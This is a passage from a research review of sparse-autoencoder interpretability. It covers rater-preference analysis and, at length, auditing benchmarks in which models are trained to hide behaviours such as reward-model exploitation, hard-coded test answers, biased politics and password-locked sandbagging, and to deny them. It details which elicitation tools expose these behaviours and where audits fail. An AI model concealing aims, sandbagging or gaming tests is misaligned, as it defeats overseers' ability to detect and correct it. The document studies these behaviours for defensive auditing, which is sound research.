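Only the regression uses the raters' choices, so a developer can run the other steps before paying for any ratings. Those steps can show whether the responses differ in the ways the developer wants to ask about. For example, raters for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instructions to discuss their values. The responses in PRISM differed mostly in tone and in whether the model would engage with a topic such as abortion. Those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as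 whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature there. In the strongest examples, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied. Raters had the opposite preference in HH-RLHF, a dataset meant to make models helpful and harmless, where engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets and may be training on contradictory signals without realising it.

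Some of the preferences are easy to misread. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that raters disliked the emphasis because it had little to do with the question. A model trained on these ratings might still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant.

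To test whether the refusal finding could improve training, the researchers used LMArena's votes to train a reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices and is then used to score responses when training a chat model. It was right on 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2 per cent, with no clear change in the rest of the benchmark. The swap also changed the ranking of chat models computed from LMArena votes, shifting the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

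This is good evidence that the feature identified votes that made the reward model unsafe, though a language model could probably have found them too once somebody suspected the problem. The researchers used a language model to identify refusals, which appeared in 8.8 per cent of LMArena pairs. They compared the swapped votes only with the original ones, and did not test another way of choosing which pairs to swap.

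Researchers had also found the problem without an SAE. Earlier work had shown that training on LMArena data made models less safe, and Zeng and colleagues had traced this to the votes by prompting language models and clustering their outputs. However, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025), which prompts a language model to propose principles that explain individual choices, missed it. Across five datasets, 43 of the SAE method's 50 leading features were significant predictors of raters' choices, compared with 28 of 50 principles. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. When the researchers put both lists for that dataset into one regression, eight principles and four SAE features remained significant.

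The SAE seems to improve on the embeddings it starts from. When Movva and colleagues replaced it with principal components, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, an average of 4.9 of the 32 directions had names that passed the check, compared with 19.6 for the SAE.

The method captures raters' preferences more fully in some datasets than in others. The SAE features achieved 93 per cent of a reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, so much of what the HH-RLHF raters rewarded is missing from the list. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The method would therefore be a poor way to detect that raters reward convincing mistakes.

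### Searching with a dictionary that already exists

Movva and colleagues train a new SAE for every dataset. Jiang and colleagues instead analyze any text with a single SAE that the company Goodfire had already trained on Llama 3.3 70B. They need no ratings or other labels to find which features tend to occur in the same documents.

The researchers tried this on 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open chat model. Features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts correlated with a feature for hope in the responses. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct" in answers to maths problems. The developers had told the model that wrote those answers to include it. The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, more often when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even on coding questions.

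A language model read the same examples in batches of 1,000 and proposed up to ten correlations per batch, but it missed this one. A simple count of repeated phrases would probably have found the phrase, but not the kinds of prompt that trigger it. The phrase is harmless, but the same search might find a more worrying behavior.

A language model may do better than an SAE when the difference between two collections is large and simple. Jiang and colleagues compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from others, and scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it recovered the genre. GPT-5, asked directly for the main difference, scored 0.90, while the SAE scored 0.75. On responses rewritten in different tones, the SAE scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored 0.78.

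The SAE is also useful for finding texts that have a property but don't mention it. In a search for text from a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one in which the words repeated. But the SAE did much worse at finding sexually explicit text in the Pile, with an average precision of 0.06 against 0.44 for embeddings with a language model's help. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the relevant texts first. The SAE's closest feature was for erotic stories, so it may have missed other explicit material. Anyone using it to filter training data would need to check for gaps like this.

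### Describing a whole turn

An SAE that processes one token at a time produces a lot of output on long conversations. With 128 active features per token, a 250-token response produces 32,000 values. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes this volume as an obstacle to studying transcripts, along with the many features that respond only to syntax or particular words.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations of all the tokens in a turn before training the SAE:

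x̄ = (1/n) Σ xₜ

where n is the number of tokens and xₜ is the activation at token t. The average has as many dimensions as a single activation, so the SAE itself needs no changes, and each turn now has about 128 active features however long it is. Details that vary from word to word tend to cancel out, leaving those that persist, such as topic and tone. Training on about 1.6 million turns from a 7-billion-parameter model took an hour and a half on four H100 chips.

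In one example, a chatbot is asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 and answers 95. The ordinary SAE's active features concern digits and arithmetic, but the new SAE has an active feature labelled as incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind. That label may be too specific, since a feature for the puzzle itself would get the same label if chatbots usually got it wrong. Checking whether the feature is also active on the correct answer, 88, would help settle this. The researchers also picked their examples by hand to show the contrast.

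Their larger test used 2,000 turns. Claude summarised each turn under 24 headings, then judged which list of features described the turn more completely. It preferred the turn-averaged features to the ordinary token-by-token ones 80 per cent of the time when the ordinary list ranked features by their highest value on any token. But when Claude had to use a list to pick the right turn out of ten, it was correct 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones. Averaging therefore seems better for studying a model's manner or persona, while token-by-token features seem better for finding an odd phrase like Tulu 3's.

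The two lists were compared on how closely they matched a summary that a language model had already written. For a single turn, reading the summary would be simpler.

### When reading once is cheaper

The savings from a dictionary come mostly from reuse. Jiang and colleagues counted the tokens that their SAE method and two language-model methods processed when comparing collections of responses, in millions:

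| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against the model it came from | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without two added prompts | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The SAE method reduced token use most in the first row, by a factor of seven to eight, where it could reuse the same responses. Llama processed them once, using 2.4 million tokens. Naming and summarising the features took another 1.1 million, or about 0.4 million for each of the three comparisons. The summarising method used about 8.4 million tokens per comparison because it processed the responses again every time. At these rates, a fourth comparison among the same ten models would take roughly twenty times as many tokens without the SAE. For one-off comparisons, the SAE method only roughly halved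 token use. These figures count tokens, whose price varies by model, and leave out training the SAE, which Goodfire had already done.

A language model could also read each text once and store a reusable summary, like the 24-part summaries Claude wrote for Der and colleagues. Researchers could then use the summaries to answer later questions. This would narrow the gap, though the summaries would cover only the topics in their headings. A dictionary has similar limits. When Jiang and colleagues tried a smaller SAE with 16,000 features, it found none of the unusual combinations they had planted, and it had no feature labelled as Croatian, the language of some of the planted texts.

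Reuse also fails when each dataset has its own dictionary. To compare raters' preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues again needed a language model to judge 10,000 pairs from each.

A sparse dictionary is most likely to be worth using when it already exists, covers the subject, and will help answer many open-ended questions about the same large collection of texts. If the developer has a specific question, such as which responses are refusals, it makes more sense to have a cheap language model label the texts once and keep the labels.

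## Auditing models trained to hide a behaviour

An outside auditor may have no access to a model's training data, and even a developer who has searched the data may not know what the model learned from it. They can instead examine the trained model, but questioning it may not be enough, because a model with a hidden aim could behave well whenever anyone seems to be checking. SAEs looked promising for auditing because their features might reveal information missing from the model's answers, and DeepMind included auditing in its list of "signs of life".

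The best-known test is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to keep this aim secret. Teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model, with SAEs among their tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim.

The game looked like a success for SAEs, but semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact wording, later proved to be a good baseline when run over the training data. Marks, who worked on the game, took this as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than researchers had realised.

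In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described a rerun of the game with an investigator agent, a language model that uses tools to audit another model. The agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of runs. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop combined their findings, the figure rose to 42 per cent. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent, and results from one model with one hidden aim don't establish how useful a tool is in general.

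### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench has 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. All are made from Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One kind of model gives purely positive feedback to anyone who works at Anthropic, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another responds to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expect.

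Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained all the models not to confess to it.

The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model and give it instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them to be right. The researchers compared 13 configurations: chat alone, and chat with each of twelve additional tools. They ran each configuration 16 times on each target model, for a total of nearly 12,000 audits.

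Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples text from the model. Prefilling makes the model begin its reply with words the agent has chosen. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion has the model continue raw text with no chat format. Each tool also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

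The white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering vector, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The logit lens shows which words a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer.

The SAE tool uses the public dictionary that Goodfire trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran each target model on 50 general questions of the kind an investigator might ask, and recorded the 50 strongest features at every token of layer 50. If the questions had 20 tokens each, this would give 50,000 entries, far too many for the agent to use. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore discarded features about syntax and other low-level properties of text, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme. The tool dropped every token that scored below 0.4, a threshold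 the researchers chose by trying eleven values on twelve of the models.

The agent receives only the finished list. It cannot choose the questions or run the SAE on its own conversations, so it cannot follow up a clue by looking at the features again. General questions may also produce no sign of a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

### What the agent found with each tool

The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. Scaffolded text completion raised this to 58.0 per cent, scaffolded user sampling to 53.2 and scaffolded prefilling to 51.6. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles and one kind of steering vector were the best white-box tools, but neither matched the three scaffolded tools.

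How well the black-box tools worked depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in about 85 per cent of runs on the models trained on documents. Since each group contains the same number of models, its average on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31 per cent. A model that has learned from documents about PRISM-4 readily produces similar text when asked to continue a document. On the hardest quarter of the models, which had all learned from conversations, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

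SAEs helped most with a model that opposes AI regulation. The model expresses scepticism when the conversation turns to specific laws, so an agent that never raises the subject will not see this. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. The SAE list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs.

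Simpler tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The model was one of the twelve that the researchers had used to tune their tools, including the SAE filter, so the SAE result may be somewhat inflated. The case shows that public SAE features can point an agent to a subject it would otherwise have missed, although the agent could also find this one with other tools.

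The model that favours Anthropic's researchers was harder to audit. Chatting with it rarely revealed the behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes messages as a user, revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. The sampling tool had in effect recovered the trigger, which a list of features from general questions would be unlikely to contain.

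### From evidence to a guess

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced accurate evidence did not always improve the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the evidence separately from the agent's success by giving each tool's outputs to a language model that already knew the hidden behaviour and asking whether an output revealed it or pointed clearly to the right area.

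For the models that cheat on coding tests, for example, one feature on the SAE's list was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who knows the secret can see the connection at once, because such problems come with test cases and the model hard-codes the answers to them. But the label only indicated the subject, and the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. To expose the behaviour, it would have had to think of what the model might be doing wrong, then set an impossible problem and check whether the solution was fake.

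It is easier to recognise that a feature fits a known behaviour than to work out an unknown behaviour from the feature. The SAE methods for labelled text avoid much of this difficulty because they keep only the features that predict the labels. An auditor has no labels showing which replies came from the hidden behaviour, so every feature on the list is a candidate, including features for coding, politeness and AI assistants that would be active in a harmless model too.

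The problem also occurs with black-box tools. Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic, puts a model through many scripted scenarios. Its summaries directly described one model as growing increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, which was the model's hidden behaviour, but the agent mistook this for ordinary flattery of the user. Access to the summaries lowered the overall success rate to 30.9 per cent, partly because the agent relied on them and explored less by itself.

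Misleading evidence did more harm. Steering the models towards honesty, with a vector computed from honest and dishonest replies, often made them claim faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Agents also made poor use of good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Scaffolding helped by making the tool produce many varied results from a single call.

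A more capable agent might get more out of the SAE list, for instance by turning each feature into several specific hypotheses and testing them. But it would probably also get more out of chat, so a stronger agent would not necessarily make the SAE more useful relative to chat.

### Secrets in a model's activations

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, removed much of the agent's work from the test. They told a small language model, the auditor, what kind of secret to look for, gave it one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool, and asked it to guess the secret. This test comes closer to measuring whether the SAE contains the information.

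They trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows an instruction hidden in encoded text without revealing it. The third answers questions assuming the user is a woman, or in another version a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

To choose features, the researchers used a formula adapted from document search:

score(f) = a × log(1/d)

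Here a is the feature's average strength on the chosen tokens, and d is the share of tokens in a large text collection on which it is active. The second factor favours rare features. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average strength of 4 that is active on half of all tokens scores about 2.8, while one with an average strength of 2 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about 18.4. AuditBench's tool ranks features by strength alone, so features that are strong in almost any conversation can rank highly.

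The auditor received either descriptions of the best features or the tokens whose vectors were most similar to the features' directions. The table shows results for exchanges that were direct attempts to get the secret. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and those for the encoded instruction are scores out of 100 for how close the best of five guesses came.

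| Information for the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| SAE feature tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Model writes as the user | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

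SAE descriptions were clearly the best white-box source for the user's gender. They worked about as well, at 85.4 per cent, when the exchange was an ordinary question about posture or running. With descriptions from the original model, the auditor scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so the signal came from the secret that the model had learned. SAE descriptions suit gender because it is a broad concept that affects many words. When the secret was a particular word or instruction, comparing the activations directly with the model's vocabulary worked as well or better, and required no dictionary.

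The black-box methods did best for every secret. They use the model's tendency to continue text plausibly. A model trained to deny its secret as an assistant may still complete a sentence that begins to reveal it, or reveal it when writing as the user.

Almost no method recovered the secret word when the auditor's model asked for it directly. A model can refuse such a request without representing the word in its activations, and a dictionary can detect only what the activations contain. When the model was giving hints, and so had to use the word internally, SAE tokens raised the auditor's success from 42.1 to 84.7 per cent. Comparing activations with the vocabulary gave 85.1 per cent and the logit lens 84.0, so here too, methods that need less compute found the secret about as often as the SAE did.

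*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of the same word game, reported that a feature for "smile" was strongly active across the replies of a model that had "smile" as its secret word and never said it. Such examples can depend on how researchers train the model. In a first draft of their own study, Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models for the word and the gender on little besides the secret, and white-box methods recovered the word unrealistically well. They then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, and the figures above come from these new models.

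### Asking an oracle

An activation oracle is meant to give an answer in plain language instead of a list of features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one from a copy of each model they studied. The user runs the target model on a text, takes some of its activations and adds them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens in a prompt. The rest of the prompt is a question, such as what the model's secret word is. The oracle learns to answer from about a million examples of tasks that include describing the instructions a model was given, classifying texts and predicting the words before or after those the activations came from.

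None of these examples involve a model with a secret. Oracles still outperformed the best white-box method on all three of Cywiński and colleagues' tests, including the SAE on the gender test. They found the secret word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the logit lens, and also outperformed the best black-box method on that test. On the encoded instruction they scored 59, well below the black-box methods.

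Training an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on H200 chips, and it also works on versions of the model that others fine-tuned later. It therefore competes directly with a public SAE, which researchers can also reuse. An auditor can use the oracle to answer a specific question, while an SAE gives the same features whatever the question.

But an oracle's answers are hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong without indicating uncertainty. In one test, they fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered about 14 per cent of questions about that person correctly. Researchers can at least check an SAE feature by looking at examples of the texts that activate it and by switching it off to see what changes, which may matter more when confirming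 a suspicion than when forming one.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The black-box methods that did so well on AuditBench would help less if a model had nothing to reveal by accident. Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during an evaluation, may be such a case, because the only outward sign is a low score, which a weak model would also get.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. One of these, called Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The red team gave the three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract false suspicion. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models.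 It classified one of the five correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing Cedar.

Linear probes trained to detect deception responded to Cedar on many of the tests, but the harmless models' unusual behaviour also triggered them. Fine-tuning a model on a single correct answer from the test was the most useful method. It restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes also improved the harmless models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. With this method and another 80 person-hours, the blue team classified two of the five models correctly.

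The blue team did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. After the game, Taylor and colleagues applied Goodfire's public SAE to the two sandbaggers, both based on Llama 3.3 70B. During the tests, some of the sandbaggers' strongest features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. In the original Llama, more of the strongest features related to the task, such as step-by-step reasoning.

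The researchers also examined a feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". Its activation rose more from ordinary prompts to the tests in Cedar without the password than in Cedar with the password or the original Llama. But the feature was not among Cedar's strongest, and its strength correlated only weakly with how much Cedar underperformed. The comparison also required the original model and the password, neither of which the blue team had.

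Even the original Llama would have looked suspicious, because its strongest feature on the tests was about refusing an unethical request, although it refused nothing. The researchers knew which models were sandbagging when they looked, which makes it easy to read meaning into a feature about errors. They still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the blue team. The AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, is more positive and describes SAEs and probes as useful for identifying sandbagging, though fragile and easily confused. Since nobody tried SAEs under the conditions of the game, the evidence supports only the claim that they produced some leads worth checking.

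A later method also produced a partial signal. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes such copies describe what they have learned. With the add-on, the two sandbagging models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of replies, compared with 15.8 per cent for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Neither sandbagging model described the specific way it was underperforming.

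### Whether the tests were fair to SAEs

Some features of these tests probably favour white-box methods. The researchers instilled a single behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which can leave traces in the activations that are unusually easy to read. A tendency that emerged gradually over a developer's full training process might be more diffuse. SAEs did poorly on AuditBench despite this advantage, so more realistic models would not obviously improve their results.

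Goodfire trained its SAE on the original Llama, before the hidden behaviours existed, so the SAE can show a behaviour only through concepts Llama already had, such as AI regulation. A dictionary trained on the altered model might contain more specific features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested this on models with planted aims, such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse. It ranked features by how much more strongly they activated on prompts that brought out the aim than on control prompts. The first relevant feature ranked twelfth with an SAE trained on the altered model and ninth with a crosscoder. An auditor could easily check that many features, but the ranking requires prompts that already bring out the hidden aim, and finding those is much of an auditor's work.

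The design of a tool can also matter a great deal. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a version that was built from different examples and applied the vector differently. On the models trained on documents, the agent's success rate rose from 35–39 per cent to 83–91 per cent. The original white-box tool had made the agent worse, but the new version worked about as well as scaffolded text completion on the same types of model. AuditBench's SAE tool, which uses fixed questions and ranking by strength, may have similar room for improvement.

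The other methods are improving too. AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with an introspection adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best white-box tool. Those figures seem to predate a correction to AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the training data that made some models follow their replies with an invented user message. They retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. Their best black-box tool now has a success rate of 58.0 per cent, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it first appeared.

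AuditBench's main results all come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B, but these may be less reliable test cases. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. If a model seldom shows its hidden behaviour, an agent's failure to find it is weak evidence about the agent's tools.

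## Predicting decisions when a model's explanations are missing or false

Black-box methods did best in most of the tests on models with hidden behaviours, largely because the right prompt could make the models reveal those behaviours. This makes it hard to tell what a white-box tool contributes. If an auditor works out a model's secret from a list of SAE features, but a well-chosen question would also have revealed it, the success is weak evidence that the dictionary helped. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder. They built a benchmark of 720 small models and controlled how much each one would reveal about itself when asked.

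### A limit on what a tool can add

Suppose someone wants to predict a model's answer Y to a new input X. They already have D, a set of inputs with the model's answers, and V, whatever explanation the model gives when asked. W is the output of a white-box tool. Write Acc* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

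Here I is conditional mutual information, the average amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If the tool only repeats what the examples and the explanation already imply, I is zero and the best predictor is no more accurate with it. If I is 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits), accuracy can rise by at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or five percentage points.

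To prove the bound, let p be the probability of a "yes". The best predictor guesses the more likely answer and is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. Learning W can raise this accuracy only by changing p, and the gain is at most the average size of the change. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, that average is at most the expression on the right.

The bound applies to an ideal predictor. A real auditor may overlook a pattern in the examples until a tool highlights it, so a tool can help without adding information.

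### One planted rule

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no about cases described by ten fields, five numeric and five with two possible values. The cases are cars to buy, films to watch, or requests that may violate a policy. Each copy learned its own randomly generated decision tree, which checks one field after another until it reaches an answer. The tree's depth, from 1 to 4, is the number of fields it uses.

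In an example of depth 3, an AI system receives a request from an unauthorised user with a trust score of 22. The request has a complexity of 85 and an estimated risk of 90, oversight is low, and logging is off. The planted rule checks oversight, then logging, then whether the risk is above 70, and outputs "yes"; the other seven fields don't affect the result.

A model with faithful explanations would add that it answered "yes" because oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above 70. A model with false explanations would give the same answer but cite the unauthorised user, the high complexity and the low trust score. All three are true of the request, so the explanation sounds reasonable, but the planted rule doesn't use them. The researchers produced the false explanations by following a second tree that shared no fields with the real one. A third group of models learned only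 to answer yes or no.

There were 20 models for each combination of depth, topic and type of explanation. Each learned from 100,000 examples, and the researchers kept a model only if it followed its rule more than 95 per cent of the time.

In the test, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on the same ten inputs, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 new inputs. Because the inputs were random, no method could gain by choosing more informative ones. In a blog post about *Pando*, one of the researchers contrasts this setup with AuditBench, where Petri had a much larger budget than the SAE tool.

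### What helped

The first three columns of figures show the percentage of new answers predicted correctly. The last column is an F1 score for how well the written rule named the right fields in models without explanations. F1 combines the share of named fields that were right with the share of right fields that were named.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanations | Faithful | False | Right fields |
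|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |

The researchers got explanations by making the model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". This beat every white-box method when the explanations were faithful, but did slightly worse than the examples alone when they were false. GPT-5.1 also named the fields in the false explanations more often than expected by chance.

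SAE features made no difference, and circuit tracing, which uses public transcoders to estimate how features influence each other and the answer, did not help either. Its apparent disadvantage compared with giving no explanations could be noise, because the 90 per cent confidence intervals are a little over two points either way. Only gradient attribution and relevance patching helped consistently. Relevance patching helped most at depths 2 and 3, where it added more than six points. At depth 4 it still identified the right fields far more often (56.7 against 34.0), but accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8. A tree of that depth has 16 endpoints, more than ten examples can cover.

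A simple program with no access to the model's internals was nearly as accurate as relevance patching. It generated 200,000 candidate trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and predicted decisions by a vote among them. Its accuracy was 77.1 per cent without explanations and 78.5 per cent with false ones, compared with 78.7 per cent for relevance patching with false explanations. The program had an advantage because it was built on the fact that the rules were trees. Still, GPT-5.1 had evidently not used all the information in the ten examples, so part of the gain from relevance patching may have come from pointing it to patterns already in them. Relevance patching was better at identifying the right fields than the program, which scored 68.0 on that measure.

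It is unclear which type of explanation ordinary models come closest to giving. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' own explanations help an observer predict their answers to related inputs, which is its criterion for faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection and may be coherent but misleading. Ordinary models' explanations probably fall somewhere between the two extremes that Zhong and colleagues' models represent, and an auditor will seldom know where.

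### Gradient attribution and relevance patching

Before its first layer, a model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the decision is to each of these vectors. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let e_t be the embedding of token t. The token's importance is the length of the gradient:

s_t = ‖∂Δ/∂e_t‖

A large value means a slight change to the embedding would considerably shift the balance between "yes" and "no". A field's importance is the sum of the values for all its tokens, such as the digits of a price. The calculation needs access to the model's weights, but no dictionary or extra training.

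In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and see how the output changes. This measures the component's effect directly but needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, a common shortcut, covers all components at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, so the estimates for larger changes can be badly wrong where the network is far from linear. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, another approximation of activation patching, which is meant to fix this.

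Normalization, a step in which a model divides an activation by its own size, shows the problem. If an activation is just the number 4, dividing it by its size gives 1. Replacing the 4 with −4, a change of −8, gives −1, so the result changes by −2. But a slight change, say from 4 to 4.1, leaves the result at 1, so the gradient is zero and the shortcut predicts −8 × 0 = 0. Relevance patching treats the divisor as a constant 4, so it replaces the gradient with a coefficient of ¼ and predicts −8 × ¼ = −2, which is correct. The prediction is exact only because 4 and −4 have the same size, but relevance patching's estimate is usually closer than the gradient's.

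Relevance patching applies similar rules to other nonlinear parts of the network, including attention. Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to work out who receives an object. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the gradient shortcut had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

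Zhong and colleagues' version, which has no second input, keeps the modified coefficients and uses them in place of the gradient to score the fields.

### What the tools responded to

In one model, the planted rule was to buy any used car. For a used BMW, relevance patching gave the highest score to the car's condition (7.85), followed by its price (6.82) and year (4.80). The SAE tool ranked features by their gradient-based effect on the answer. At the last layer, the labels of its top two features referred to artistic or cultural expressions and to legal or structured standards. Another version of the tool kept only features with car-related labels. Its list included "describing condition", but features for the BMW brand and for car models scored higher, and these would presumably be active for any BMW.

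Zhong and colleagues used 80 car-buying models to calculate how much of the variation in each tool's scores for the five two-valued fields depended on which field it was, what value it had, and whether it was part of the planted rule. Being part of the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in relevance-patching scores and 19 per cent in gradient attribution scores, but less than 2.5 per cent for the logit lens and all the SAE tools. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field it was, so they would look much the same whatever rule the model had learned.

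The researchers also used the scores to classify each of the ten fields as in or out of the rule. Relevance patching had an average AUROC of 0.90 and gradient attribution 0.85, while the SAE tools scored 0.50 or 0.51, which is about chance. The researchers conclude that gradient methods track which fields drive the decision, and that the other tools mostly show how the model represents the task.

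The SAE part of this result depends heavily on labels, because a field's SAE score was based on the features whose labels mentioned that field. The labels of the features that the main SAE tool selected almost never mentioned any field, so most of its scores were zero and couldn't have distinguished the fields, whatever the features responded to. For example, the feature labelled as legal standards might respond to used cars in the fine-tuned model. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the labels didn't identify the important fields, but weaker evidence that the features didn't contain that information. An auditor who has only the labels couldn't use the information even if the features did contain it.

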